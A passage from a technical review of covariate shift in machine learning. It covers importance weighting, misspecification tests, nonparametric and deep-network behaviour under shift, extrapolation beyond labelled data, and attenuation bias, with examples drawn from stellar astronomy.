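An analyst can check for misspecification without target labels. Halbert White proposed a test for it in econometrics in 1981. If the model is correct, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same answer for any fixed set of weights, so a clear difference between them is evidence against the model. In the small example, weighting changes the line's slope from 1.667 to 2.333, which indicates that a straight line is the wrong model.

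Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, turned White's idea into a check against a chosen range of shifts. An imagined adversary reweights the data to make the model's loss as large as possible, within limits the analyst sets. The analyst fits the model twice, once ordinarily and once to minimise this worst-case loss. If the ordinary fit's worst-case loss is clearly higher than the other fit's, reweighting could help for some shift in the range. If the two are about equal, the ordinary fit is probably good enough.

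They tried this on ten real datasets, eight of them classification problems. With a linear model, the two losses differed significantly on two datasets, one about liver disorders and one about cars' fuel economy. With a more flexible model based on Gaussian kernels, neither difference remained significant. They also tested several reweighting methods with the linear model on shifted test sets. Reweighting reduced the error on the two datasets where the losses had differed. On the others, it did not significantly reduce the error and sometimes increased it.

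This is good evidence that misspecification determines whether weights help, and that a richer model can serve the same purpose. It is weaker evidence that a model can ever be rich enough to make weights unnecessary in general. Wen and colleagues write that "almost all models are misspecified on real datasets", and they found that a strong enough adversary made every dataset appear to need correction. A difference may also be statistically insignificant only because the dataset was small. The quadratic in the small example would pass White's test whatever the true values of y were, because weights cannot change the fitted curve.

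### Flexible models without a fixed formula

Nonparametric methods assume only that the true relation is smooth in some sense. They do not fix the number of coefficients in advance, so the fitted function can become more detailed as labels accumulate. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, predicts the label at x from the k labelled cases closest to x. Weighting those cases has little effect on the prediction, since cases close to each other usually have similar weights. Where labelled cases are rare, the k nearest are farther from x, and the error grows.

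Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how much harder a shift makes classification. For every typical target input x and every radius r, they compare the probability that source and target put within distance r of x. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which

P_source(within r of x) ≥ C · P_target(within r of x) · (r/Δ)^γ

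where C is a positive constant and Δ is the diameter of the whole input space. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. If the target is uniform between −1 and 1 and the source density falls to zero at x = 0 in proportion to |x|², then γ = 2. If part of the target lies outside the source's support, γ is infinite. When γ = 0, labels from the target speed up learning only if they far outnumber the source labels. When γ is infinite, source labels contribute almost nothing to the rate.

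Their lower limits on the error hold even for a learner with unlimited unlabelled data from both groups. Such a learner would know the density ratio exactly, so even perfect weights could not beat these limits. An unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier comes close to reaching them.

Kpotufe and Martinet also note that γ is infinite for two normal distributions that are far enough apart, so in the worst case the problem may be hard for any method. Yet for linear regression, such a shift requires a moderate number of extra labels under Ge and colleagues' formula. The results differ because linear regression assumes the relation is a straight line, which can be learned from data anywhere, whereas a relation known only to be smooth has to be learned from data near each target case. Following the advice to use a richer model therefore means giving up the assumption that the strongest result for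 unweighted fitting depends on.

For regression, the closest match to the advice is kernel ridge regression, which picks the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and λ, here the strength of the penalty, controls how much roughness costs. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true function has a finite norm of this kind. If the density ratio never exceeds a bound B, the unweighted fit is as good as any method's, up to logarithmic factors, provided that λ suits the shift. For one common degree of smoothness the best choice and the resulting error are proportional to

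λ ∝ B^(−1/3) · (σ² log n / n)^(2/3)

error ∝ (B σ² log n / n)^(2/3)

The shift therefore has the same effect as dividing the number of labels by B, and an eightfold increase in B halves the best penalty. Where labels are rare, the usual penalty pulls estimates too far toward the default, so a weaker one helps. In the earlier example, with 20 labels and a penalty equivalent to two extra cases at 0.7, the estimate at x = 2 was 2.35, while the true value was 4. A penalty equivalent to half a case would raise the estimate to 3.34.

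Even where weights are unnecessary, the analyst still has to take the target into account, because an ordinary held-out test favours the penalty that suits the source, which is too strong for the target. Ma and colleagues also show that a closely related method fails under shift, although it is optimal without one. The method minimises the squared error over all functions whose norm is no larger than the true function's. Under shift, its worst-case error can be at least proportional to B³/n². If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), that error never falls to zero, while the error of well-tuned ridge regression shrinks as n^(−2/9).

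When the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment V², the argument for the unweighted fit no longer works. A weighted fit achieves nearly the same rates as before, with V² in place of the bound B, if the weights are truncated at √(nV²), which is about 63 for a thousand labels and V² = 4. The analyst then needs to know the density ratio itself, rather than just a bound on it.

All these guarantees assume that the true function belongs to the class the method searches. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) study what happens when it does not, for example when the method assumes a smooth function and the true one has a jump. As the number of labels grows, unweighted kernel ridge regression then converges to the best approximation for the source distribution, and the weighted version converges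 to the best approximation for the target. This extends Shimodaira's result for simple parametric models to flexible ones. The difference between the two approximations may be small in practice, since a flexible class usually contains a function close to the true one, but using a large model does not guarantee that it disappears.

### Networks that fit every label

Deep networks often have enough parameters to fit every training label exactly. If a regression network does this, every residual is zero, so the weighted squared error is zero whatever weights the examples have. The weights can then affect only which of the many perfectly fitting functions training finds.

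Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much the weights still affect classification. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. They tried 17 weightings, from counting each cat 256 times as heavily as each dog to the reverse. For each weighting, they trained the network from nine random starting points, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) each time.

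Early in training, the importance weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation. After a majority vote over the nine random seeds, an average of 82 percent of the 17 weight settings agreed on a test image's label. Networks with the same weights but different seeds agreed 78 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the vote averages away some randomness, but a huge change in the weights evidently mattered little more than a change of seed.

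Earlier theory on linear networks suggests why. For a correctly classified case, the usual classification loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. Multiplying the loss by 256 is the same as reducing m by about 5.5, since e^5.5 is about 256. When a network can separate the classes, training keeps increasing the margins without limit, so a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear models, the boundary converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Its position depends on where the nearest cases lie, not on how heavily each is weighted.

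L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training without penalising large parameters, did not restore it. The weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, but lost it when Byrd and Lipton removed the rescaling. In the small example with 20 labels, the weights likewise raise the estimate at x = 2 from 2.35 to 3.53 under the original penalty, but would change nothing without a penalty. The correction's strength therefore depends on the penalty, which is a problem in practice because the analyst usually chooses the penalty for other reasons.

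These experiments weighted examples by class, as for label shift, rather than by input. Their results also depended on very long training. In a test with BERT, a pretrained language model, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights can still make a difference in ordinary fine-tuning. Removing some of the cat or dog images from the training set did change the final network's predictions, and weighting the remaining ones more heavily did not undo the change.

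Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading effect formally, based on how gradient descent affects margins. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that this work also supports a role for weights, because it bounds the target error of networks trained with them. According to Kimura and Hino, when training stops after a finite number of steps, the value of weighting depends on how it affects the margin and how well it balances the two distributions. Under the later theory, weights may therefore still be useful in deep learning, but their effect depends on when and how training stops.

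### Limits of a better model

A richer model predicts better only when there are enough labels to fit it well. In the small example with noise of standard deviation 4, the quadratic has a lower total error than either the unweighted or the fully weighted line only above about 100 labels. It needs about 165 to beat the line with half-strength weights. With fewer labels than that, the analyst predicts better with a model known to be wrong, and the mix of inputs matters again for such a model. Many labelled samples are too small for the richer model, especially in the region that matters most. Regularisation doesn't avoid the problem, because a strong penalty also keeps the fit away from the truth.

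No one can certify that a model is well specified. Tests such as White's can reveal a misfit, but a model that passes may still have one that the data did not expose under the weights tried. The advice to improve the model is still useful if the analyst treats specification as a matter of degree. When the remaining misfit is small everywhere in the labelled range, it cannot cause a large error however the mix of inputs changes within that range, and precision becomes the main concern.

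Labels that cover the target cases better improve precision more directly than weights or a richer model. If the labels in the example were spread across x in the same proportions as the target cases, the quadratic's error from scatter would fall from 7.2σ²/n to 3σ²/n, so fewer than half as many labels would give the same precision. But this requires labels where the target cases are. With none at x = 2, the labels at x = 0 and x = 1 determine only a and b + c, so the quadratic could take any value at x = 2.

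Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, built a classifier that makes this dependence explicit by multiplying the evidence for each class by p_source(x) / p_target(x). Its predictions therefore approach even odds where labelled cases are rare relative to target cases. In an illustration with two inputs, adding squared and cubic features reduced its loss on the target from 0.74 to 0.53, mainly through improvement where source and target overlapped. Where the source density is close to zero, so is the multiplier, and richer features barely change the prediction.

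## The case that predictions outside the labelled range are assumptions

Reweighting and better models both rely on labelled cases in the region where the target cases are. Sceptics argue that where there are no labelled cases, the prediction is an assumption built into the method, and that labels from elsewhere can neither confirm nor refute it.

### What the labels leave open

Suppose the target population in the small example also has cases at x = 3, where the labelled sample has none. The target mix is now 10, 30, 40 and 20 percent at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The density ratio at x = 3 is 0.2 divided by zero, which is infinite, and the labelled sample has no case there to weight.

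The weights at the other three inputs are 1/6, 1 and 4. They average 0.8 over the labelled sample instead of 1 because the labels do not cover 20 percent of the target. Dividing by the average weight gives an estimated mean of 2.375, which is correct for the covered 80 percent, but if y is still x squared at x = 3, the mean for the whole target is 3.70. A method such as KLIEP forces the weights to average 1, so the analyst cannot use their average to detect the missing coverage.

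A better model does not help either. The function x² fits every label exactly, but so does

x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the function equals 9 + 6c, which can be any number at all. These functions all have the same error on the labelled sample and the same held-out score, weighted or not. This is an instance of Chen and Xia's result on support, and it is why Kong, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, call extrapolation "ill-posed" without further assumptions.

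The labels still limit the target mean if the analyst has outside knowledge of y. If y must be between 0 and 10, the mean must be between 1.9 and 3.9. The width of that interval is the uncovered share times the range of possible labels, so more labels at x = 0, 1 and 2 would not narrow it.

### How different models fill the gap

The labels do not determine the value at x = 3, so the prediction there depends on the choice of model. The table uses the same labels as before, with the original weights of 1/6, 1 and 6 for the weighted line.

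| Model | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line | 4.87 | 6.53 | 16.53 |
| Weighted line | 6.20 | 8.53 | 22.53 |
| Quadratic | 9 | 16 | 100 |
| Regression tree or single nearest neighbour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Straight segments joining the labels, last one continued | 7 | 10 | 28 |
| Gaussian process with prior mean 0.7 | 3.39 | 1.36 | 0.70 |

The two lines misfit the labels, which is a reason to doubt them. The other four models fit every label exactly, but their predictions at x = 3 still range from 3.39 to 9. The quadratic is right if the square law continues, and the tree is right if the relation levels off at 4.

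A regression tree divides the range of x at a series of thresholds and predicts the average label in each piece. The pieces at either end have no outer limit, so their averages apply to every x beyond the training data. Nearest neighbours behave the same way, because far from the data the same few labelled cases remain the closest. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, illustrate this with a cubic function and training data between −2 and 2, where the predictions of a forest of trees go flat at both edges. They note that this can be desirable, since the predictions never leave the range of observed labels. It can also be a serious limitation, because a tree trained only on redshifts up to 1 can never predict a higher one.

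A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, with a prior mean m and a kernel K that sets how strongly values at different inputs are related. Its prediction has the form

f(x) = m + Σ a_i K(x, x_i)

where the labels determine the coefficients a_i. With a standard kernel, such as the Gaussian one of width 1 in the table, K falls to zero as x moves away from the labelled inputs, so the prediction returns to m. The process also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. In the example this grows from zero at the labelled inputs to 72 percent of its prior value at x = 3 and 99 percent at x = 4.

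That widening is useful, but its scale is also an assumption. If the analyst sets the prior standard deviation to that of the labels, about 1.2, the prediction at x = 3 is 3.39 with a standard deviation of 0.86. Under the square law, the true value is more than six standard deviations away.

Neural networks are harder to describe, and researchers do not fully agree about them. Many use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, w·x + b) for some weights w and constant b. Along a ray from the origin, each such unit switches on or off at most once, so the output of a network with one layer of these units is a straight line beyond the last switch. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that very wide networks of this kind approach their final slope at a rate of one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, predictions became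 linear almost as soon as inputs left the training range, and linear fits there always had an R², the share of variance explained, above 0.99.

Such networks therefore fail on most curved relations. Xu and colleagues found large errors outside the training range for quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The networks extrapolated linear targets well, but only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. When some input variables took only positive values, or one never varied, the networks could get even a linear relation wrong. A two-layer network with a squaring activation instead of ReLU extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacked squares produce higher powers.

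Shen and Meinshausen describe neural networks as arbitrary outside the training range, and cite work by Dong and Ma in which two-layer networks agree perfectly on one distribution but differ greatly on a wider one. This is compatible with ReLU networks having a predictable shape far from the data. They become linear along any given direction, but the slope depends on the direction and on the details of training, so two networks can still make very different predictions there.

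### Deep networks that return to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a different pattern for images and text. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift toward the constant prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the mean label for squared error (0.7 in the small example) and the proportion of each class in the training data for ordinary classification.

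The experiments covered eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifted test data included blurred photographs of faces, sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, skin images from other countries, and reviews by other Amazon customers. A source-target classifier measured the size of each shift. Its average probability is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when it can separate them perfectly. As this score rose, the outputs moved closer to the best constant, and the trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures. The Amazon result is somewhat weaker evidence because the test set kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, in order to strengthen the shift, and a network may be less confident about those anyway.

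Kang and colleagues argue that training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of directions that the training inputs use. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's biases, which are fixed terms, mostly determine the output. Passed through the remaining layers, the biases give something close to the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues measured both the shrinking signal and the near-optimal constant in trained networks, and proved versions of these results for simplified networks.

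There are clear exceptions. On images of handwritten digits altered to fool the network, the signal grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant when the images were blurred but away from it when they contained speckled noise. Its age estimates went up with the noise, so Kang and colleagues suspect that it mistook the speckles for wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus make a network's output more extreme if it contains a stronger version of a feature that the network relies on.

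A network could show both this behaviour and the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, because the two groups moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs ever larger along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues changed what the images contained while keeping the pixel values within their usual limits, and their proof covers only inputs of length at most 1. How a network behaves far from its training data therefore depends on how the inputs in the application differ from that data.

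A prediction that drifts toward a constant can still be wrong. If faint galaxies have higher redshifts on average than the labelled ones, a network that drifts toward the labelled mean will consistently estimate their redshifts too low. The drift helps when the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues set up such a case with ten image classes, where a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −4 and declining to answer 0. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier that did about equally well on familiar images almost never declined.

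### Whether all learning is extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) claim in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that nearly every prediction is extrapolation when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. That would make the sceptical argument much less useful. They count a prediction as interpolation if its input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, meaning it is a weighted average of them, and as extrapolation otherwise.

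Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of the sample if the sample is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if it is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion. They also measured real images, using the 512 numbers that a pretrained network computes for each one. With 10 of these numbers chosen at random, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30. Since such networks classify test images well, they conclude that a point's position relative to the hull is a poor guide to accuracy.

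*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, so new points usually fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when they come from the same distribution. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), checking whether a point is inside the hull becomes useless once there are more dimensions than samples. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification needs extrapolation beyond the hull even with 64 features, but describes its extent as "significant yet limited".

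The argument about support still holds, because the support of a distribution is different from the hull of a finite set of points drawn from it. Ordinary test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so they are inside its support even when they are outside the hull. A point can also be inside the hull but outside the support. If the small example had labels only at x = 0 and x = 2, this would be true of x = 1, and the value there would be as undetermined as the value at x = 3.

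The hull results are a reason not to trust every prediction inside the support, because in many dimensions even a large sample leaves wide gaps. Predictions in those gaps also rely on assumptions, usually that the relation is smooth. An analyst can test those assumptions with held-out labels from the same source, but labels from that source can't test the assumptions behind a prediction at x = 3.

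### Assumptions with support of their own

Researchers who extrapolate usually accept that they are making assumptions, but they reply that good evidence supports some assumptions, either from physics or from patterns in the labelled data.

The usual model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise η to the function's output, so labels at x = 2 scatter around g(2) and contain no information about g(3). Shen and Meinshausen instead assume Y = g(X + η), which adds the noise to the input. Suppose g always increases, equals x² from zero upward, and η is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The labels at x = 2 are then g(1) = 1 and g(3) = 9. Because g increases, the higher label must come from the positive noise, so the value at x = 3 can be learned without a single case there. An ordinary regression would average the two labels to 5 and lose this information.

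Engression, the method they propose, therefore fits the whole distribution of y at each x. A network takes x and some random numbers and produces simulated labels. Training maximises the energy score

½ E|Z − Z′| − E|Z − y|

where Z and Z′ are two simulated labels and y is the real one. The second term pulls the simulated labels toward the real ones, and the first stops them from collapsing to a single value. Shen and Meinshausen prove that under the input-noise model engression can recover a strictly increasing or decreasing g beyond the labelled range, which least squares cannot do. More noise helps, because it reaches further.

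The labelled data can test part of this assumption. In the example, the higher label at x = 0 and the lower label at x = 2 should both equal g(1). But labels of 1 and 9 at x = 2 fit equally well with a mean of 5 and ordinary noise of ±4 at that input, in which case the 9 is unrelated to x = 3. Shen and Meinshausen say that the input-noise model suits many real datasets. They also show that, for quadratic models, engression falls back on a straight line when the input-noise model is wrong. This avoids arbitrarily large errors, but the line is still a guess.

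Kong and colleagues use a causal assumption instead. They suppose that two hidden factors produce each input, x = g(c, s), and that the label depends only on c. They consider inputs with a familiar c but an s that never appeared in the training data, such as a picture of a cow on the moon, which should still be labelled a cow. If s affects only some of the pixels, such as the background, they prove that c remains identifiable however unusual s becomes. If s can affect every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, then c must take a finite number of values and s must stay close to the training support. For example, a cat that is recognisable from slightly to one side may look like another animal from behind.

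These conditions suit recognising objects better than estimating quantities. They fail when the factor that has moved out of range also affects the label, and Kong and colleagues say that extrapolation is then impossible. This happens at x = 3, because y depends on x. It is also a problem for faint galaxies, because redshift varies with brightness as well as colour.

For galaxies, physics provides a stronger basis for extrapolation. In template fitting, the analyst takes a library of galaxy spectra, stretches each one by a factor of 1 + z, and calculates its brightness in every colour band. The estimated redshift is the z whose calculated colours best match the observed ones. A sharp step in a spectrum at 400 nanometres appears at 600 when z = 0.5 and at 800 when z = 1, whether or not anyone has labelled a galaxy at that redshift. The method still assumes that the library contains spectra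 like those of the target galaxies, which is hardest to check for faint galaxies.

### The Cannon

*The Cannon* (Ness, Hogg and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in stellar astronomy that lies between physical models and pure regression. It estimates three labels for each star: temperature, surface gravity and iron content. The data came from APOGEE, an infrared survey that mostly observes red giants. The survey's own software compares each spectrum with theoretical ones, which rest on simplified physics. The Cannon uses no theoretical spectra and instead learns from 542 reference stars in 19 clusters, then labels about 55,000 others.

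The Cannon predicts the spectrum from the labels, the reverse of what an ordinary regressor does. At each wavelength, it models the star's brightness as a quadratic function of the three labels, with ten coefficients fitted to the reference stars. To label a new star, it searches for the three label values whose predicted spectrum best matches the observed one. The survey can have a different mix of stars from the reference set as long as spectra depend on the labels in the same way in both, which is the condition that defines label shift. But the quadratic function also has to hold for stars whose labels lie outside the reference range.

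When Ness and colleagues left out one reference star at a time, the typical error was 95 kelvin in temperature and 0.24 in the logarithm of surface gravity. When they left out a whole cluster at a time, the errors grew to nearly 150 kelvin and 0.4. Leaving out clusters is a better test of extrapolation, because removing a cluster can empty a region of label space, while removing a single star usually leaves similar stars in the training set.

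To test how much the results depended on which reference stars they had, they resampled the reference set twenty times and refitted the model each time. They then compared the twenty sets of labels for about 670 stars spread evenly over the range of estimated labels. Where reference stars were plentiful, the estimates varied about as much as the formal errors predicted. Where the method extrapolated, they varied considerably more. The Cannon's labels also differed from those of the survey's own software by more than the expected errors only where it extrapolated, and those differences were systematic. Neither method had a ground truth in those regions, so the comparison does not show which was more accurate.

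A large scatter in this test is a good reason for caution, but a small one does not justify confidence, because resampling shows how firmly the labels fix the coefficients of the chosen model without testing the choice of model. In the small example, the quadratic would give exactly 9 at x = 3 in every resample that included all three inputs, whatever the true value was. Ness and colleagues say that polynomials "extrapolate badly" and suggest replacing them with Gaussian processes, though these would also require an assumption, that predictions return to a prior mean.

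The worst failures involved a type of star missing from the reference set. Hot, fast-rotating stars have few clear lines in their spectra, and The Cannon labelled them as cool giants of about 4,000 kelvin with very little iron. That temperature is well inside the reference range of 3,500 to 5,300 kelvin, and the iron content is also within its reference range. Ness and colleagues published a flag for stars whose estimated labels fall outside the reference set, but a flag that relies on the estimates can miss a star whose estimates are badly wrong. These stars still stood out because they formed a group with a physically implausible combination of labels, and the survey's software had already marked them as rotating.

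### Refusing to extrapolate

Another response is to make estimates only where there are reference cases. Aguilar, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar characterization with photometric colors from J-PLUS and 2MASS surveys*, did this for stars with brightness measurements in 15 bands, which give 105 colours. They combined clustering with a modified nearest-neighbour method that restricts estimates to regions of colour space with reference stars. They criticise neural networks because predictions in poorly sampled regions are effectively extrapolations and can be biased. Each estimate comes with a "neighbourhood" value, and smaller values go with lower uncertainty.

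Aguilar and colleagues obtained labels for about 5.6 million stars, and these agreed with measurements from spectra. This coverage depends in part on how they built the reference set, which contains 10,787 stars from one spectroscopic survey, 4,768 from another, and 5,510 synthetic stars from theoretical models. The observed stars reach down to an iron content of about −2.4 on the usual logarithmic scale, where the Sun is at 0, and the synthetic ones extend this to −4.0. The spectroscopic stars they held out for checking go no lower than about −2.5. Below that level, the method has reference points but no observations that confirm them, so the extrapolation comes from the stellar models instead of the regressor.

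### Simulated training data and its cost

Synthetic stars are an example of a common strategy of filling the gap in the labelled sample with simulated cases. This can work well when the simulator is based on well-tested physics. A simulator can also produce any mix of cases the analyst wants, which removes the covariate shift.

However, the simulator's errors become the estimator's errors, and they can spread to other inputs. Suppose the small example has 100 real labels, split 60, 30 and 10 across x = 0, 1 and 2, and the analyst adds ten simulated cases at x = 3. The true value there is 9, but the simulator gives 7. The fitted quadratic now predicts 7.15 at x = 3. It also predicts 3.54 at x = 2, where it was exactly right before, because a single quadratic cannot pass through all four values. A regression tree with a separate piece for each input would confine the error to x = 3.

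The benefit of simulated cases also depends on how much information the covariates contain. In *The Synthetic-Oversampling Method*, Miller (2015) used only four colours to search for extremely metal-poor stars, which have at most a thousandth of the Sun's iron content. The labelled sample of about 170,000 stars included some, but they were too rare for an ordinary fit to pick out reliably. With synthetic examples added, the method found about 20 percent of the known ones, and about 5 percent of the stars it selected were genuine. This still improved on other searches that used the same kind of filters, and about 65 percent of the false alarms were at least very metal-poor.

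Miller's synthetic stars filled out a sparse region more than an empty one. They also kept the original sample's bias towards warm stars, which came from the survey that provided the labels. Miller warned that predictions are unreliable unless the training set represents the unlabelled stars, and applied the models only to stars very similar to the training stars.

The theoretical spectra in the J-PLUS study have limits of a different kind. The models exclude rotation and stars younger than a billion years, and they give brightnesses in another survey's nearly identical filters. These choices are reasonable for most stars in the sample, but for a star that does not fit them, the reference set can contain a synthetic neighbour that matches its colours but has the wrong labels. The simulated sample then covers the whole target population, but its relation between x and y differs from the real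 one.

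## The case that the relation has changed or is blurred by noise

Labelled cases can have the wrong relation between x and y for reasons other than a faulty simulator. Some researchers think that much of what analysts treat as covariate shift is conditional shift. Weights on x cannot correct conditional shift because they leave the average label at each x unchanged. If that average is wrong for the target, exact weights and a perfect model of the labelled cases both reproduce the error.

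The relation can differ because the world has changed, because of how cases got their labels, or because the labels are wrong. If the inputs are noisy, a change in the mix of cases alone can also make it differ.

### The example with noisy inputs

Suppose the recorded value of x in the small example is sometimes wrong. One in five cases with a true x of 1 has a recorded value of 2, and one in five with a true x of 2 has a recorded value of 1. The labels are exact, y is still the square of the true x, and recording errors are equally common in both groups.

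| Recorded x | Share of labelled sample | Share of target population | Mean y in labelled sample | Mean y in target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26% | 36% | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 2.71 | 3.67 |

True 1s outnumber true 2s in the labelled sample, so three in seven of the cases recorded as 2 are really 1s, compared with one in nine in the target population. The change in the mix of true x is a covariate shift, but an analyst who sees only the recorded x faces a conditional shift.

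A model that returns the correct mean label at every recorded value predicts a target mean of 1.91, and exact weights on the recorded x give the same figure. The true mean is still 2.70, so the shortfall is 0.79, more than twice the 0.33 from fitting a straight line to clean data.

### Attenuation bias

Noise in an input also flattens a fitted line, an effect statisticians call attenuation bias or regression dilution. Ting (2025) argues in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* that this effect explains why estimates in astronomy are often too low for the highest true values and too high for the lowest.

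Suppose y = βx, but the recorded input is x plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ_x, unrelated to x or y. Let σ_range be the standard deviation of the true input in the labelled sample. The least-squares slope is the covariance of input and label divided by the variance of the input. The noise adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at βσ_range², but it adds σ_x² to the variance. Therefore

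fitted slope = β · σ_range² / (σ_range² + σ_x²) = β / (1 + (σ_x / σ_range)²)

The formula does not include the sample size, so adding labels makes the estimated slope more precise but does not correct it. It does not include label noise either, because that noise scatters points around the line without tilting it. Ting tested the formula on simulated data with a true slope of 2, error-free labels and true inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5. The fitted slopes shrank as the formula predicted.

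For a star, the input might be the brightness at one wavelength, relative to the star's overall level. Ting takes σ_range to be 0.1, since even strong absorption lines vary by at most about 10 percent between stars. The slope is then multiplied by 0.99 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, 0.9 at 30 and 0.5 at 10. These figures are optimistic because, as Ting later notes, 0.1 is closer to the full range of variation than to its standard deviation. If the variation is uniform over that range, the standard deviation is 0.029 and the factor at a ratio of 100 is 0.89.

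Curved relations suffer more. For a term in x to the power n, Ting derives an approximate factor of

1 / (1 + n²(σ_x / σ_range)²)

When σ_range is ten times σ_x, the approximation gives 0.96 for a square and 0.92 for a cube. In simulations with noise larger than the signal, the attenuation was stronger than the approximation implies.

### A correct average that still compresses the truth

It is easy to conclude that a flattened line is a bad predictor, but within the source population it can be the best one possible. Let y equal the true input, and let the true input be normal with mean μ and variance 1, with normal noise of variance 1 on top. The mean of y at a given recorded value is then

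½ · recorded value + ½ · μ

If μ is 0, the best prediction at a recorded value of 2 is 1, because noise has pushed up many of the cases recorded there from lower true values. The line of best predictions has a slope of one half and a mean squared error of 0.5. Using the true slope of 1 instead would double the error to 1.

The same line compresses the true values. Cases with a true value of 2 have recorded values that average 2, so their predictions average 1. An astronomer who wants the smallest typical error for a catalogue would keep the flattened line, but one who used it to count stars with extreme values would badly undercount them.

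This compression can occur in both linear and nonlinear models. If a regressor returns the exact mean of y given x, the slope of its predictions plotted against the true labels equals the share of the variance in y that x explains. If x explains half the variance, the slope is one half, whether the regressor is a line, a forest or a network. Ting extends the argument to networks because they end in a linear step applied to transformed inputs, but did not test any. The share of explained variance gives a more general reason to expect the effect. It also suggests that noise is too narrow an explanation, since compression also occurs when the inputs are precise but omit something that helps predict y.

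Now let the target population have a mean of 2. The best prediction at a recorded value of 2 is 2, but the line fitted to the source still gives 1. Across the target population, the predictions average 1, while the true values average 2. Weighting the labelled cases does not help, because the relation between y and the recorded input in the source is exactly a straight line, so any set of weights gives that same line in a large sample. For the same reason, White's comparison of weighted and unweighted fits would not detect the problem.

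Uneven sampling of the training data can change the amount of attenuation, although Ting treats it as irrelevant. Ting is right in the sense that no choice of sample removes attenuation, but the formula includes the sample's spread. Doubling the standard deviation of the true inputs from 1 to 2 would raise the slope in this example from 0.5 to 0.8. If the target still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the steeper line compresses true values less, but its mean squared error there is 0.68 instead of 0.5.

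### Many noisy inputs

Most estimators use many inputs, and whether this reduces the attenuation depends on how the inputs are related. Ting shows that if they vary independently and each contributes separately to y, every slope shrinks by its own factor, however many inputs there are. If they all respond to one underlying quantity, their errors partly cancel. For example, averaging 25 equally good copies of an input whose noise variance equals its signal variance would raise the factor from 0.5 to 0.96.

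Stellar spectra fall between these extremes. Ting trained linear regressions on 1,000 synthetic spectra like those of the APOGEE survey, with error-free labels for iron content between −1 and 0. At first only the iron content varied, so the wavelengths were almost perfectly correlated. With the 100 most sensitive wavelengths, the slope of estimated against true iron content was 0.998 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 and 0.85 at a ratio of 10. With only ten wavelengths, the slope was 0.99 at the higher ratio and 0.63 at the lower. A slope of 0.63 means that a star with a true value of −1 gets an average estimate of about −0.82. Some elements, such as potassium and vanadium, have only about one strong line in these spectra. With a single wavelength, the slope was 0.72 even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.

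Letting the stars' temperatures vary made the wavelengths less correlated. With 100 wavelengths and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the slope fell to 0.97 when temperatures varied by up to 500 kelvin either way, and to 0.81 for 2,000 kelvin, an extreme case in which the analyst knows almost nothing about temperature. Blurring the spectra to the lower resolution of surveys such as DESI also increased the attenuation.

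### Remedies for noisy inputs

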